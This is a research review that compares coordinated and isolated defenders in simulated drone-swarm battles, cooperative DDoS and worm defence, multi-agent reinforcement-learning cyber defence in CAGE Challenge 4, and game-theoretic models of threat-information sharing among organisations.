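*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a report from the US defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, provides the clearest comparison of coordinated and uncoordinated drone defenders. Between 8 and 12 intruders fly towards 4 to 8 sites. The defenders have 10 to 16 faster drones and are never outnumbered. When a defender catches an intruder, both are out of the fight. The defence succeeds only if it stops every intruder.

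Under the first tactic, each defender chases the nearest intruder. Under the second, which Allen calls "coverage-aware", a central coordinator chooses the targets. It gets 1 point for the first defender it sends after an intruder, 0.1 for the second and even less for a third. It also loses up to 0.25 points per defender, depending on how far the defender is from its target. A first pursuer is therefore worth at least 0.75 points at any distance, and a second is worth at most 0.1. Since there are always enough defenders, every intruder gets at least one pursuer.

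The third tactic starts from the same kind of assignment but plans the defenders' flight paths as a game against intruders who try to get away. It can also switch targets if another pairing looks better. These are the estimates for intruders that make sudden turns on the way:

| | Nearest intruder | Coverage-aware | Game-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which every intruder was stopped | 14.6% | 94.6% | 96.8% |
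| Intruders stopped | 80.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Sites reached | 19.2% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

Allen ran the nearest-intruder tactic 1,000 times and the others 500 times each. The 95% intervals for the first row are 12.5% to 16.8%, 92.5% to 96.4% and 95.1% to 98.2%. With intruders that flew straight, the success rates were 15.7%, 95.8% and 96.6%.

The report mainly claims that game theory improves on the coverage-aware tactic, with a 99.9% probability that it does so for evasive intruders. But the improvement is about two percentage points, while ensuring that every intruder has a pursuer adds eighty points. The second result seems much more important for someone designing a defence.

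A defence that has to stop every intruder needs a success rate much higher than 80% against each one. If ten intruders each had an independent 80.2% chance of being stopped, the defenders would stop all ten in only 11% of runs, which is close to the observed rate.

Eighty per cent is also better than one would expect from the leaker formula. In the formula, a second shot at the same attacker is used up. In Allen's simulation, if two drones chase one intruder and the first catches it, the second is still flying and can turn towards another, though often too late to catch it.

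All the defenders in Allen's simulation had the same perfect information, so it measures only the benefit of dividing targets, as does Ullah and colleagues' experiment with language-model defenders. The coordinator cut failures from about 85% to 5%, a much larger effect than the auction had in Ullah and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Allen's defenders faced at least eight intruders instead of two or four, so they had more chances to leave one uncovered.

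Allen's setup favours coordination in other ways. It has as many defenders as attackers, or somewhat more, which is close to the ratio at which dividing the attackers among defenders helps most in the leaker calculation. The coordinator can see every drone and reach every defender without delay. The intruders can't see the defenders, and their turns follow a schedule set before the run, so they never exploit a gap. Allen lists all of these as limitations except the ratio of defenders to attackers. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with twenty or forty intruders, and with a radio that sometimes fails.

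### When the assignment is already perfect

An earlier simulation shows what limits a defence once the assignment problem is solved. Munoz, a Chilean naval officer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, modelled a ship that launches its own drones against 50 to 100 attacking drones. The ship detects every attacker and immediately assigns one, two or three defending drones to it, without error. A defending drone that gets close enough destroys its target 85% of the time.

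Munoz varied eleven factors and measured the share of attackers destroyed, starting with 151 combinations that he ran 50 times each. Five factors mattered: the defending drones' speed and endurance, the number launched per attacker, the number of hits the ship could survive, and the attackers' approach speed. The defending drones' blast range wasn't among them, which surprised him. He reasoned that a drone must first be able to reach its target for its warhead to matter, and that it will then eventually get close enough without a large one.

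If every defending drone reaches its target, an attacker survives *n* drones with probability 0.15^*n*. Of a hundred attackers, an average of 15 would get through if the defender sent one drone at each, 2.3 if it sent two and 0.3 if it sent three. But sending three at each would take 300 drones, and Munoz doubts that a ship could store that many.

Most of those drones would not be needed. If the first of three destroys the attacker, the simulation treats the other two as lost. Munoz suggests that drones able to communicate in flight could switch to new targets, so the ship could carry fewer. If every surplus drone could switch in time, destroying a hundred attackers would take only about 100/0.85 = 118 drones on average. Networking the drones would therefore help even if the ship assigned them perfectly, but Munoz didn't simulate this.

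His measure also mixes the drones' performance with the number of hits the ship can survive. A run ends when the ship reaches that number, and the count leaves out any attackers that drones already in flight might still have destroyed. So a ship that can survive only one hit gets a low score partly because its runs stop early. Munoz also warns that if the drones rely on the ship for their targets' positions, a single hit on its communications could leave all of them without a target.

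Because the assignment is always perfect, the study can't show how much coordination helps. A later thesis at the same school, *Multi-Agent Task Negotiation Among UAVs to Defend Against Swarm Attacks* (2012), modelled groups of friendly drones that negotiate which attackers to engage as a swarm approaches a surface target. In another, *UAV Swarm Tactics* (2013), Gaertner combined an agent-based simulation of swarm combat with a Markov model, which describes a fight as a series of random steps from one state to the next. He raises the possibility that drones will need different tactics from those of human pilots.

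### Swarms in the air

Live tests of one swarm against another are rare, and the best known was a contest between students. In April 2017, teams from three US military academies flew against each other at Camp Roberts in California. *Swarm vs. Swarm* (2017), an article by the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which built the aircraft, describes the contest and the software behind it. Each team had to defend a large inflatable flag on the ground while attacking its opponent's. It chose 25 aircraft for a 30-minute battle in an airspace 500 metres on a side and 78 metres high.

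One tactic, called Greedy Shooter, followed the nearest-target rule. Each aircraft went after the closest enemy without consulting its teammates, so several could attack the same one. Its success rate in simulation was 50%. GTRI researchers had also written software that let aircraft negotiate targets among themselves, without a leader. The article gives no success rate for negotiation, so it doesn't show how much negotiating helped. The researchers also found that the old pairing of a leader and a wingman had advantages over more complicated algorithms.

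The contest was not designed to compare coordinated teams with uncoordinated ones. The team that got its aircraft into the air first had an advantage, as Lanchester's square law would predict for a side that starts with more aircraft in the fight. But teams also scored points for launching as many aircraft as possible, so the rules may account for some of that advantage.

Each aircraft in the contest had information about all the others, and sharing it strained the wireless networks that linked them. GTRI researchers didn't expect aircraft to have such complete information in real combat, and they were using simulations to find out how much information aircraft need for negotiating over targets to improve their results.

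## Cooperative response in computer networks

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, an attacker orders many hijacked computers to flood one server with traffic until it can't answer its real users. A defender who can detect the flood usually can't stop it alone, whereas a defender in a swarm attack can often stop an attacker it can see. The flood is easiest to detect next to the server, but by then it has mixed with legitimate traffic and may have filled the connection. It is easiest to separate from legitimate traffic near the hijacked computers, where the attack may go unnoticed. The victim therefore needs help from networks that are not under attack themselves.

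### Teams of software agents

Kotenko and Ulanov (2007), in *Investigation of Cooperative Defense Against DDoS*, simulated this problem with teams of software agents. The attacking team has "daemons", which send the flood, and a "master", which coordinates them. The defending teams belong to different networks and can include five types of agent:

- samplers collect traffic data and look for anomalies
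- detectors combine the samplers' data, decide whether there is an attack and direct the rest of the team
- filters drop packets that match the detector's rules
- limiters drop a share of all packets addressed to the victim
- investigators try to disable the attacking agents

Kotenko and Ulanov compared three ways for defenders to cooperate. They used their own agents to build versions of two existing designs, COSSACK and DefCOM, and added a design of their own called full cooperation.

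| | What the defenders exchange | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| COSSACK | The victim's detector sends a description of the attack to detectors in other networks | Each detector looks for attacking computers in its own network and filters their traffic |
| DefCOM | The victim's detector sends an alert to limiters and filters | Filters near the sources drop attack packets and mark legitimate ones, which the limiter lets through |
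| Full cooperation | Other teams' samplers send traffic data to the victim's detector | The victim's detector sets rules on other teams' filters as well as its own |

The simulator models individual packets and the internet protocols that carry them. All three designs used the same detection method, which looks for a sudden increase in new source addresses. The attack began after 300 seconds, and the daemons forged their addresses using real ones from the same network. Kotenko and Ulanov considered this the hardest kind of forgery to detect. They planned to measure the traffic before and after the victim's filter, and how often the defence blocked legitimate packets or let attack packets through.

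In all three cases, the defenders detected the attack at around 350 seconds, and traffic inside the victim's network then fell. Full cooperation blocked the most attack traffic. With COSSACK, traffic stayed fairly high just outside the victim's network, where it could still clog the connection. Kotenko (2010), in *Agent-based modelling and simulation of network cyber-attacks and cooperative defence mechanisms*, ranks DefCOM second and COSSACK third. Both publications show the results as graphs, without totals or error rates, so the size of the differences is unclear.

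Kotenko also tested partial cooperation. In one version, the victim's team could use other teams' filters; in another, it could receive data from their samplers; in a third, it could do both, but only with some of the other teams. Full cooperation with every team again did best, and Kotenko says that sharing the samplers' data played the crucial role. This may be because a borrowed filter is useful only if the detector has identified what to block.

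### The missing isolated case

Kotenko lists a "no cooperation" scheme, in which every team works alone, but neither publication reports results for it. His conclusion that cooperation greatly improves defence therefore rests on comparisons between networked defenders. These comparisons can suggest which kind of cooperation works best, but not how much better it is than none.

Even the ranking is uncertain, because the designs differ in equipment as well as in what they share. The full-cooperation teams have investigators, which the descriptions of the other two designs don't mention. Kotenko attributes DefCOM's second place to the limiter in front of the victim's network, but a limiter could also help a defender who shared nothing. He also measured traffic at a filter for COSSACK and full cooperation, but at a router with four connections for DefCOM.

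In another of Kotenko's experiments, the attackers changed their methods, unlike the fighters in RAND's infantry simulations. A single defending team detected the first flood within about 50 seconds by measuring traffic volume, and disabled some of the attackers' daemons. At 600 seconds, the attackers raised each daemon's intensity from 0.5 to 0.83, at which three daemons send about as much traffic as five at 0.5. They also began forging addresses. The volume test no longer worked, so the defending team switched to looking for new addresses and detected the flood again within about 100 seconds.

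This experiment has only one defending team, so it doesn't test cooperation. But it suggests that a description of an attack can quickly go out of date, so defenders who share one may have to keep updating it. Kotenko credits such updates for a further fall in traffic between 400 and 450 seconds under full cooperation.

### The "nervous network"

Kotenko and Shorov (2012), in *Simulation of Protection Mechanisms against Botnets*, compared connected and unconnected defences against botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. In their "nervous network", a form of decentralised intrusion response, routers collect traffic data and filter packets, while a server in each part of the network analyses the data, sends instructions to the routers and exchanges information with the other servers.

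Researchers simulated a worm on a network of 3,652 computers, 1,119 of them vulnerable. In the unconnected cases, every router used one of two standard defences: Failed Connection, which looks for machines whose attempts to connect often fail, or Virus Throttling, a form of rate limiting. When the nervous network connected routers that used Failed Connection, the worm infected nearly 20% fewer computers than with Failed Connection alone. It infected nearly 10% fewer than with Virus Throttling alone, but those two cases differ in the defence used as well as in whether the routers were connected.

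The improvement is modest compared with the best results for worm warnings, perhaps because every router already had its own defence. Kotenko and Shorov don't say how many runs they averaged or how much the results varied. They did compare their models with small networks of virtual machines and correct them where the results differed, which is more validation than many simulations in this field have had.

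Their flood experiment shows more clearly why a connection can help. The routers used a defence called SAVE, which blocks packets with forged source addresses. The attackers used their real addresses, so SAVE alone detected nothing. In the connected version, a detector at the attacked server identified the probable sources, and the nervous network sent their addresses to the routers. The routers then blocked the traffic close to where it started, which the server could not do from its own position.

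This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the unconnected version had no detector at the server. A fairer one would have given the isolated server the same detector and let it filter its own incoming traffic. That might have protected the server's software, but the flood would still have filled the connection.

### Learned defenders in CAGE Challenge 4

Kotenko's agents follow rules that people wrote. In more recent studies, researchers often train defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its score. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender trained this way that responds to attacks on a working network, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks.

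CAGE Challenge 4, from a research group of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is the standard simulator for teams of such defenders. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes its layout. Two deployed networks have two security zones each, with one defender per zone, and a fifth defender guards all three zones of a headquarters. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines. The attackers start in a contractor's network that nobody defends and always keep a foothold there.

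Each defender receives alerts only from its own zones, and some are false. It can examine a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious software, restore a machine to a clean state or block traffic between zones. Restoring a machine takes five of the game's 500 steps, during which the machine is unavailable. Simulated users sometimes open phishing emails, which can let the attackers into a zone without any attack from a neighbouring one. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), which used language models as defenders in this simulator, adds that some zones are cut off from others during parts of the game.

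The score is a sum of penalties, so it is negative and numbers closer to zero are better. The defenders lose points when users can't do their work, when attackers disrupt a critical service and when the defenders restore a machine.

Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, trained a team of defenders called H-MARL Expert. Under a fixed rule, each defender repairs machines if it has evidence of an intrusion and investigates otherwise, but it learns which machine to choose. The team's average score over 100 games was −129.5, compared with −179.8 for defenders that learned everything separately. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) calls it the strongest known published defender for this simulator. But Singh and colleagues don't mention messages from teammates when they describe the information each defender receives.

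Separate learning also did fairly well in the original competition. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that its entry, in which each agent learned a policy for its own part of the network, came fifth and was the best one not based on hand-written rules. When Singh and colleagues trained the defenders with information about the whole network but let each see only its own zones during the game, the score fell to −245.7.

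### An attacker that crosses zones

Singh and colleagues explain that defenders could do well without messages because each attacking agent scans mostly within its own zone and rarely reaches into others. Each defender can therefore concentrate on its own zones without knowing much about the rest.

The researchers then changed the attackers so that an agent that knew about another zone chose half the time to scan outside its own zone. The defenders used 90% of their actions to set up decoys. When a machine in one zone contacted a decoy in another, the defender who owned the decoy sent an eight-bit message to the whole team. Three bits gave the suspicious machine's zone and four gave its number within the zone. The defender of that zone added the warning to its own evidence of an intrusion.

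The message tells the defender who can repair a machine what another defender has seen that machine do. The nervous network similarly passed information from the victim of a flood to distant routers. But the benefit was small, and Singh and colleagues show it only as a graph. They attribute the small benefit to phishing, stealthy attackers and false alarms.

The paper doesn't report the same comparison with the original attackers, so the experiment shows that messages helped a little when attacks often crossed between zones, but not that they would have helped less if attacks had crossed less often. The defenders also relied heavily on decoys, which makes them unusually good at noticing visitors from other zones.

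In another experiment, by Singh and colleagues, defenders told each other whether their zones showed evidence of an intrusion, to help decide when to block traffic. Blocking keeps attackers from spreading but also stops users from working. When the penalty for failed user access was removed, defenders blocked four times as often and did well against attackers that crossed zones. The researchers didn't test the same defenders without messages, but the result shows that the value of a warning can depend on the penalty for acting on it.

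### What a difference in score means

A small benefit from messages is hard to detect with this simulator. Rice and colleagues tested the released versions of H-MARL Expert and another defender, KEEP, and roughly reproduced the published scores. They also found that two identical defenders' scores could differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 scenarios, because the defenders choose their actions partly at random.

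Scores also vary from one training run to the next. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its training program, the average scores ranged from −317 to −190. A researcher who trains one team with messages and another without could easily mistake this variation for an effect of communication. Comparing several training runs of each team would help, as would switching off the messages in a team that has already learned to use them.

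The score also combines security with a penalty for repairs. H-MARL Expert beat KEEP by 50.9 points in one comparison, and 40.3 of those points came from the one-point penalty for each order to restore a machine. Messages could therefore raise a team's score by preventing unnecessary repairs, even if just as many attackers got in, or lower it by prompting more repairs, including useful ones.

The choice of attacker mattered much more than any of this. KEEP's average fell from −187 to −1,116 against attackers that moved faster and concentrated on doing damage. A small benefit from messages against the standard attackers is therefore little evidence of how useful messages would be against these faster ones.

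### Messages that agents learn to send

Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, let the defenders work out what their messages would mean, whereas Singh and colleagues decided this in advance. They used CybORG, the simulator on which CAGE Challenge 4 is built, but with a simpler network of three parts and one defender in each. The attacker starts among the user machines and tries to reach an important server in the last part, so it has to cross the boundaries between the parts that different defenders protect.

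Each defender can send a single bit per step. During training, the message is a real number, and the learning method, DIAL, passes feedback from the recipients to the sender, so the sender can adjust the number in the direction that would have helped the recipients. After training, the number becomes a zero or a one.

Contractor and colleagues compared these defenders with others trained by a different method, QMIX, which learns from information about the whole network. These are the average scores, where numbers closer to zero are again better:

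| | DIAL, with messages | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 95% of threats detected | −4.9 | −4.2 |
| Small network, 50% detected | −8.2 | −7.3 |
| The same, but a message allows the recipient to examine a machine | −6.4 | −7.1 |
| The same, and defenders can block traffic | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| The same, with users who cause false alarms | −18.4 | −32.7 |
| Larger network, with blocking | −26.4 | −43.4 |

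In the first two rows, the defenders with messages did slightly worse. They sometimes used the bit to warn of scans from another part of the network, but never developed a consistent code. In the third row, a defender could examine a machine after receiving a message from another defender, whereas previously it had to have seen a threat itself. DIAL's score improved by 1.8 points and QMIX's by 0.2. DIAL's lead became much larger in the games with blocking.

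The table can't show how much of the lead comes from communication, because QMIX differs from the communicating team in more than its lack of messages. The third row is the most informative because it suggests that a warning helped when it let the recipient do something it otherwise couldn't. Longer messages didn't improve the results.

*HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested learned communication in CAGE Challenge 4, but among attackers rather than defenders. The study trained six attacking agents against fixed, already trained defenders from Singh and colleagues' work. Each attacker is responsible for one part of the network and can't act until another attacker has gained a foothold there. With HiComm, an attacker chooses which part of the network to ask about and which other attacker to ask. The attacker that receives the request picks a machine in that part and sends back its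 information about that machine.

Here, higher scores are better for the attackers. IPPO and MAPPO are training methods. During training, IPPO evaluates each agent's progress from that agent's own information, while MAPPO uses information from the whole team.

| | No messages | HiComm | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 1,436 | 1,527 | 1,763 |
| MAPPO | 990 | 1,941 | 2,110 |

With MAPPO, HiComm nearly doubled the attackers' score and achieved 85% of the improvement from sharing everything, using about 8 kilobytes of messages per attacker per game instead of 8,400. With IPPO, the improvement was only 6%, and a rival communication method scored higher, at 1,623.

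The doubling overstates the benefit, because attackers without messages did unusually badly under MAPPO. The best team with HiComm still scored 35% more than the best team without messages. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

Messages would plausibly help these attackers more than they helped Singh and colleagues' defenders, because an attacker has to move between parts of the network to make progress, and what another attacker has learned about a machine often remains useful. A defender can spend most of the game repairing its own machines.

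### When a warning adds something

A simple calculation shows how the benefit of a warning depends on where the attack goes. Suppose attackers have taken over a machine, and the defender of its zone notices with probability *a*. The machine attacks another zone with probability *c*. If it does, the other zone's defender notices and correctly identifies the machine with probability *b*. If the defenders notice independently and share what they find, the chance that the machine's own defender learns of the problem rises from *a* to

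1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *bc*)

The increase is (1 − *a*)*bc*. The table uses invented figures, with *b* set at 50%:

| Chance that own defender notices | Chance that machine attacks another zone | Chance of discovery with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

Messages help most when attacks often cross between zones and defenders often miss attackers in their own zone, and they help little if either condition is missing. This fits Singh and colleagues' explanation of why their defenders gained so little. Phishing lets attackers into a zone without crossing from another, which lowers *c*, and stealth makes them harder for a neighbour to notice, which lowers *b*. The calculation ignores false alarms, which reduce the benefit further by producing warnings about clean machines.

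A flood is close to the opposite extreme. Every hijacked computer sends traffic out of its own network, so *c* is 1. If the networks where the flood starts detect none of the traffic, *a* is zero, and their chance of learning about a hijacked computer depends entirely on whether the victim can identify it and report it to them.

The formula counts a machine as discovered once its defender has received a warning. But the games run by Contractor and colleagues suggest that the defender must also be able to act on the warning.

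## Why defenders share less than would serve them

Most of the simulated defenders discussed so far shared warnings because they were programmed or trained to, but real defenders often have reasons not to. A bank that warns a rival about a break-in spends staff time, admits that it was vulnerable and helps a competitor. It may well keep quiet, even though both banks would be safer if both shared warnings.

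### A sharing game for two

Suppose two warehouse owners each learn something useful about the burglars every week. Sending a warning costs the sender 15 points, in time and lost privacy, and is worth 35 to the receiver. These numbers come from an experiment by Du, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Modeling of Multi-Defender Collaboration in a Cyber-Security Scenario*. Each cell below gives owner A's points first:

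| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 20, 20 | −15, 35 |
| A withholds | 35, −15 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 35 by withholding and 20 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 15 by sharing. Withholding is 15 points better either way, so the only equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither owner gains by switching alone) is for both to withhold, which leaves each with 0 instead of the 20 they would get if both shared.

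Sharing can become worthwhile if the game repeats. Suppose the game continues after each week with probability δ, and each owner stops sharing for good once the other withholds. Sharing every week is then worth 20/(1 − δ) on average, while withholding brings 35 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if δ is at least 15/35, or about 43%. In general, the chance of another round has to be at least the cost of a warning divided by its benefit.

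The threat works only if each owner can tell when the other has withheld a warning, but silence may just mean that the other owner saw nothing. If owners notice only a share *x* of withheld warnings, δ has to be at least 15/(15 + 20*x*), which is 60% if they notice half and 88% if they notice a tenth. The threat also fails if the owners know which week will be the last. Neither owner has a reason to share in that week, so withholding in the week before can't be punished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

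A membership rule doesn't depend on owners expecting to deal with each other again. If a club passes warnings only to owners who send their own, each owner gets 20 points by joining and 0 by staying out, so both should join. But the club also has to notice when a member holds something back. Exclusion also leaves outsiders as vulnerable as the non-members in Kannan and colleagues' worm simulations.

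### How people play it

Du and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 210 people recruited online played in groups of three for 50 rounds. Each player defended a separate network and decided every round whether to share information with each of the other two. A player lost 30 points when attacked. Points gained through sharing also slightly lowered a player's chance of being attacked in later rounds.

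Players who saw only what the others had done shared 59% of the time. Those who also saw the others' points, and whether attackers had hit them, shared 74% of the time. Both rates are far above the zero predicted for a one-round game. More than 70% of players began by sharing with both partners, but sharing declined over the rounds.

In an earlier study of the same game, by Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2021), players also tended to share less after an attack. Du and colleagues suggest that the players may have wrongly blamed their partners for the attack. If real organisations react the same way, an attack on several at once could reduce sharing just when warnings are most useful. But these players were risking a bonus of at most $1.75, and a company with customers to lose might be more cautious from the start.

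Du and colleagues built a model to explain the players' choices. Each simulated defender remembers past situations, choices and results, and picks the option with the best remembered outcome. Memories count for more if they are recent, frequent or similar to the present situation. In the version with more information, a defender also counts each partner's points, at up to half the weight of its own. This weight falls when results differ from what the defender expected.

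The model followed the overall sharing rate closely in both conditions, partly because Du and colleagues gave 70% of the simulated defenders favourable memories of sharing to match how people began. But when less information was available, simulated defenders who had just profited by withholding from a partner who shared were about 25% more likely than human players to withhold again. Human players seem to have had some reluctance to exploit a partner, which the model leaves out.

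### When protection moves the attack

How well each defender protects itself also affects the others. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) models this with several defenders and one attacker, who sees how well each target is protected before choosing where to strike.

Suppose ten owners have one warehouse each and expect one burglar. Full protection costs 10 per warehouse, and a burglary costs its owner 50. If nobody buys protection, the owners lose 50 between them. But any owner can avoid the burglar by buying slightly more protection than the rest. The others respond in the same way, and the race ends only when all ten have full protection. They have spent 100 to prevent a loss of 50. No owner gains by backing out alone, because an owner who drops protection to save 10 becomes the obvious target and loses 50.

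Lou and colleagues call the ratio between the two totals the price of anarchy. With *n* owners, a protection cost of *c* and a loss of *v*, this ratio is *nc*/*v* when *v* is between *c* and *nc*. In the example it is 2, and with twenty owners it would be 4. In a more general version of the model, where defenders can lose something even on targets that nobody attacks, the ratio levels off as more defenders join. The money they waste still grows with every new defender, and the ratio levels off only because the unavoidable losses grow too.

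This over-investment works perfectly if measured by attack success, since the burglar gets nothing. It is wasteful only because there is one burglar. If ten burglars came at once, one for each warehouse, full protection would cost 100 and prevent losses of 500. The model may therefore exaggerate how much defenders over-invest against a coordinated attack.

The opposite problem arises when an attack can spread. Protecting one target then also protects those that attackers would have reached through it, but its owner pays the whole cost. Lou and colleagues tested both effects together on artificial networks of 64 targets, which they divided among anything from one defender to 64. A successful attack could spread along each link with a fixed probability. They searched by computer for approximate equilibria and repeated each setting 40 times:

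| Chance of spread along a link | A moderate number of defenders | 64 defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Low (10% to 30%) | Mostly close to the best outcome | Far too much protection, and the worst outcome |
| High | Far too little protection, and the worst outcome | Close to the best outcome |

A single defender in charge of all 64 targets gives the best outcome by definition. When attacks rarely spread, that defender would spend little on protection, and nothing on one type of network. But 64 separate defenders, like the warehouse owners, still try to push the attacker elsewhere.

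A defender with several targets has less reason to protect one just to push the attacker elsewhere, because the attacker might move to another of that defender's targets. When attacks spread easily, such defenders invest too little in protection. The central targets most worth protecting often lay between different defenders' areas, so protecting them would also have helped the neighbours. With 64 defenders, each again tries to divert the attacker to the others, which brings their investment close to the right level because they need a high level of protection.

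Lou and colleagues also tested sections of three real power grids. Over-investment was the main problem in these grids even when attacks spread fairly easily, but only when there were many defenders. These results therefore give less reason to worry about under-investment than those for some of the artificial networks.

None of these defenders exchanged information, but the same two effects can be added to the sharing game. Let *r* be the chance that an attack on the receiver would go on to do the same damage to the sender, and *d* the chance that an attacker whom the receiver turns away does that damage to the sender instead. The sender's gain from a warning is then 35(*r* − *d*) − 15, which is positive if *r* exceeds *d* by more than about 43 percentage points. A defender whose neighbour is the easiest way into its own network should therefore warn that neighbour even if it gets nothing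 in return. A defender who expects to be the attacker's second choice has more reason than usual to withhold a warning.

### Teams with a common goal

Defenders with the same goals can still coordinate badly. Lou and colleagues contrast their work with *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (Jiang and colleagues, 2013), which studies defenders who cooperate fully but still have to coordinate. Without a common plan, two patrols may guard the same place and leave another empty, much as drones that all chase the nearest intruder let others through.

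Teams can also fail to pool what they know, even when everyone is in the same room and willing to talk. In *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics*, Rajivan (2014) asked thirty teams of three, recruited at a university and trained for the task, to find large attacks in a set of reports. Each person had eight reports. Four described attacks that at least one teammate had also read about, and two were unrelated to any other report. The other two described parts of larger attacks. The remaining parts were in teammates' reports, so the team had to combine them to recognise the attacks.

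In the first session, reports that several members had made up 50% of the reports teams held but 63% of their mentions. Parts of the larger attacks made up 25% of the reports but 16% of the mentions. Teams that talked more about what several members already knew tended to find fewer attacks.

In the second session, ten teams used slides again, ten used a wiki and ten used a display that Rajivan had designed for the task:

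| | Slides | Wiki | Designed display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of reports that several members had | 63% | 67% | 50% |
| Mentions of parts of larger attacks | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| Attacks found, out of 18 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Of these, parts of larger attacks | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The wiki gave everyone access to everyone's reports but didn't help. The display drew lines between related reports and greyed out those the team had discussed for a while. That seems to have helped, but Rajivan had entered the connections by hand, so the display also revealed part of the answer. A real tool would have to find the connections itself, and would sometimes get them wrong.

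He then built an agent-based model to explore why teams talk so much about what they already share. Three simulated analysts took turns adding to a discussion. In one version, each analyst searched for relevant information close to what it had last recalled and gave up after a few steps. In that version, the analysts mentioned shared information 3.4 times as often as unshared information, compared with 3.8 times for the human teams without the display. Agents with no motive to hide anything can therefore show much the same bias as people.

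In another version, agents had a memory aid meant to represent the display. The ratio fell to 2.7, whereas for human teams it had fallen to 1.7. The aid didn't help the agents find more attacks, but human teams with the display did find more. The model therefore explains what teams talk about better than what they find.

Rajivan describes a different problem among professional analysts. Employers often base bonuses and promotions on how many serious attacks an analyst detects personally, so analysts may keep a clue to themselves in the hope of using it later. A better display wouldn't remove that incentive.

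### Who gains from a common policy

*Shall we collaborate?* (Garrido-Pelaz, González-Manzano and Pastrana, 2016) simulated 50 organisations that depend on each other's services. An attack reduces the value of its target and of every organisation that depends on it. The target then becomes immune to that type of attack and can make others immune by warning them. Warning others can reduce the sender's current value by up to 20%.

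In each simulation, every organisation followed the same sharing policy for 200 rounds. The table shows how much higher the organisations' average value was than with no sharing:

| Each organisation warns | Random targets | Attackers prefer organisations that depend on many others | Attackers prefer organisations that many others depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% it depends on most | 5% | 6% | 2% |
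| All those it depends on | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Everyone | 64% | 33% | 32% |

A selfish organisation might choose something like the first two policies, because an attack on its suppliers would hurt it too. Most of the benefit came from warnings to organisations that could do little for the sender.

Warning everyone probably helped so much largely because the attackers had only ten types of attack and never invented another. Once everyone had heard about a type, it was harmless for the rest of the simulation.

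Some organisations also ended up worse off when everyone shared. They had generally sent more useful warnings than they received, perhaps because new attacks often reached them first. Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues suggest paying such organisations. Without payment, they would have good reason to leave, and the others would lose their best source of warnings. Organisations in the simulation couldn't choose a different policy, so it has no free riders (organisations that receive warnings but send none) and can't show whether those that lost out would leave.

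Defenders can also pool their security spending. *MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) modelled two defenders who each run part of an industrial control system and share a supplier and a corporate network. An attacker who breaks into one part can use it to reach the other. Joint defence did better than separate defence when the two had unequal budgets, probably because the richer defender's money could then go to weak points on the poorer defender's side.

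Joint defence also made up for some of the defenders' errors in judging risk. People tend to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. Abdallah and colleagues model this by replacing a true probability *p* with exp(−(−ln *p*)^α). At α = 1 the defender sees risks correctly. At α = 0.4, a 1% risk looks like 16% and a 90% risk looks like 67%. Such a defender spreads money over many steps of an attack when it should concentrate on the few that every attacker has to take. With a moderate budget, joint defence reduced total losses by 25% when both defenders had an α of 0.4 and by 10% when α was 0.8.

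Abdallah and colleagues also tested 145 students. When one step was critical, only 27% allocated their protection as an unbiased defender would. The experiment supports the claim that people misjudge where to put protection, but each student defended a network alone, so the evidence that joint defence helps comes only from the model.

### Should sharing be compulsory?

The sharing game gives a simple reason to make sharing compulsory. Both owners prefer that both share, but neither can bring this about alone. A penalty of more than 15 points for withholding would make sharing the better choice for each. Compulsion could also keep the organisations that send the most useful warnings from leaving. But it could only punish detected withholding, so the penalty would have to be larger if many cases went unnoticed. If an inspector caught one case in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 150 points.

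One objection is that a company that reports a break-in may be giving its customers evidence for a lawsuit. If that legal risk raised the sender's loss per warning from 15 points to 40, forcing both owners to share would leave each 5 points worse off than if both stayed silent. A law could reduce the loss by keeping the contents of warnings out of court, or by letting companies report through a body that removes their names. If the loss fell from 15 points to 5, each owner would still do better by withholding in a single round, but repetition could sustain sharing more easily, because the required chance of another round would fall from 43% to 14%.

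Companies also worry that sharing will expose their secrets. Writing a warning takes about as much work for two readers as for two hundred, but every extra reader might leak it, and attackers may steal the shared information. Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues also cite a model by Khouzani, Pham and Cid (2014) in which one firm can benefit from another's losses, so a firm that warns a competitor gives up that advantage. These are reasons to share only what the receiver needs in order to act. The other guards need only a description of the forged pass, not a list of what the burglars stole with it.

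The objection that defenders will rely on each other's vigilance is harder to answer, because requiring them to share what they see doesn't make them look for attacks. Suppose an owner loses 3 points for each night spent watching, every owner loses 30 if nobody notices an attack in time, and one watcher is enough to warn everybody. An isolated owner would always watch, but if ten owners have to pass on whatever they see, each may hope that somebody else is watching.

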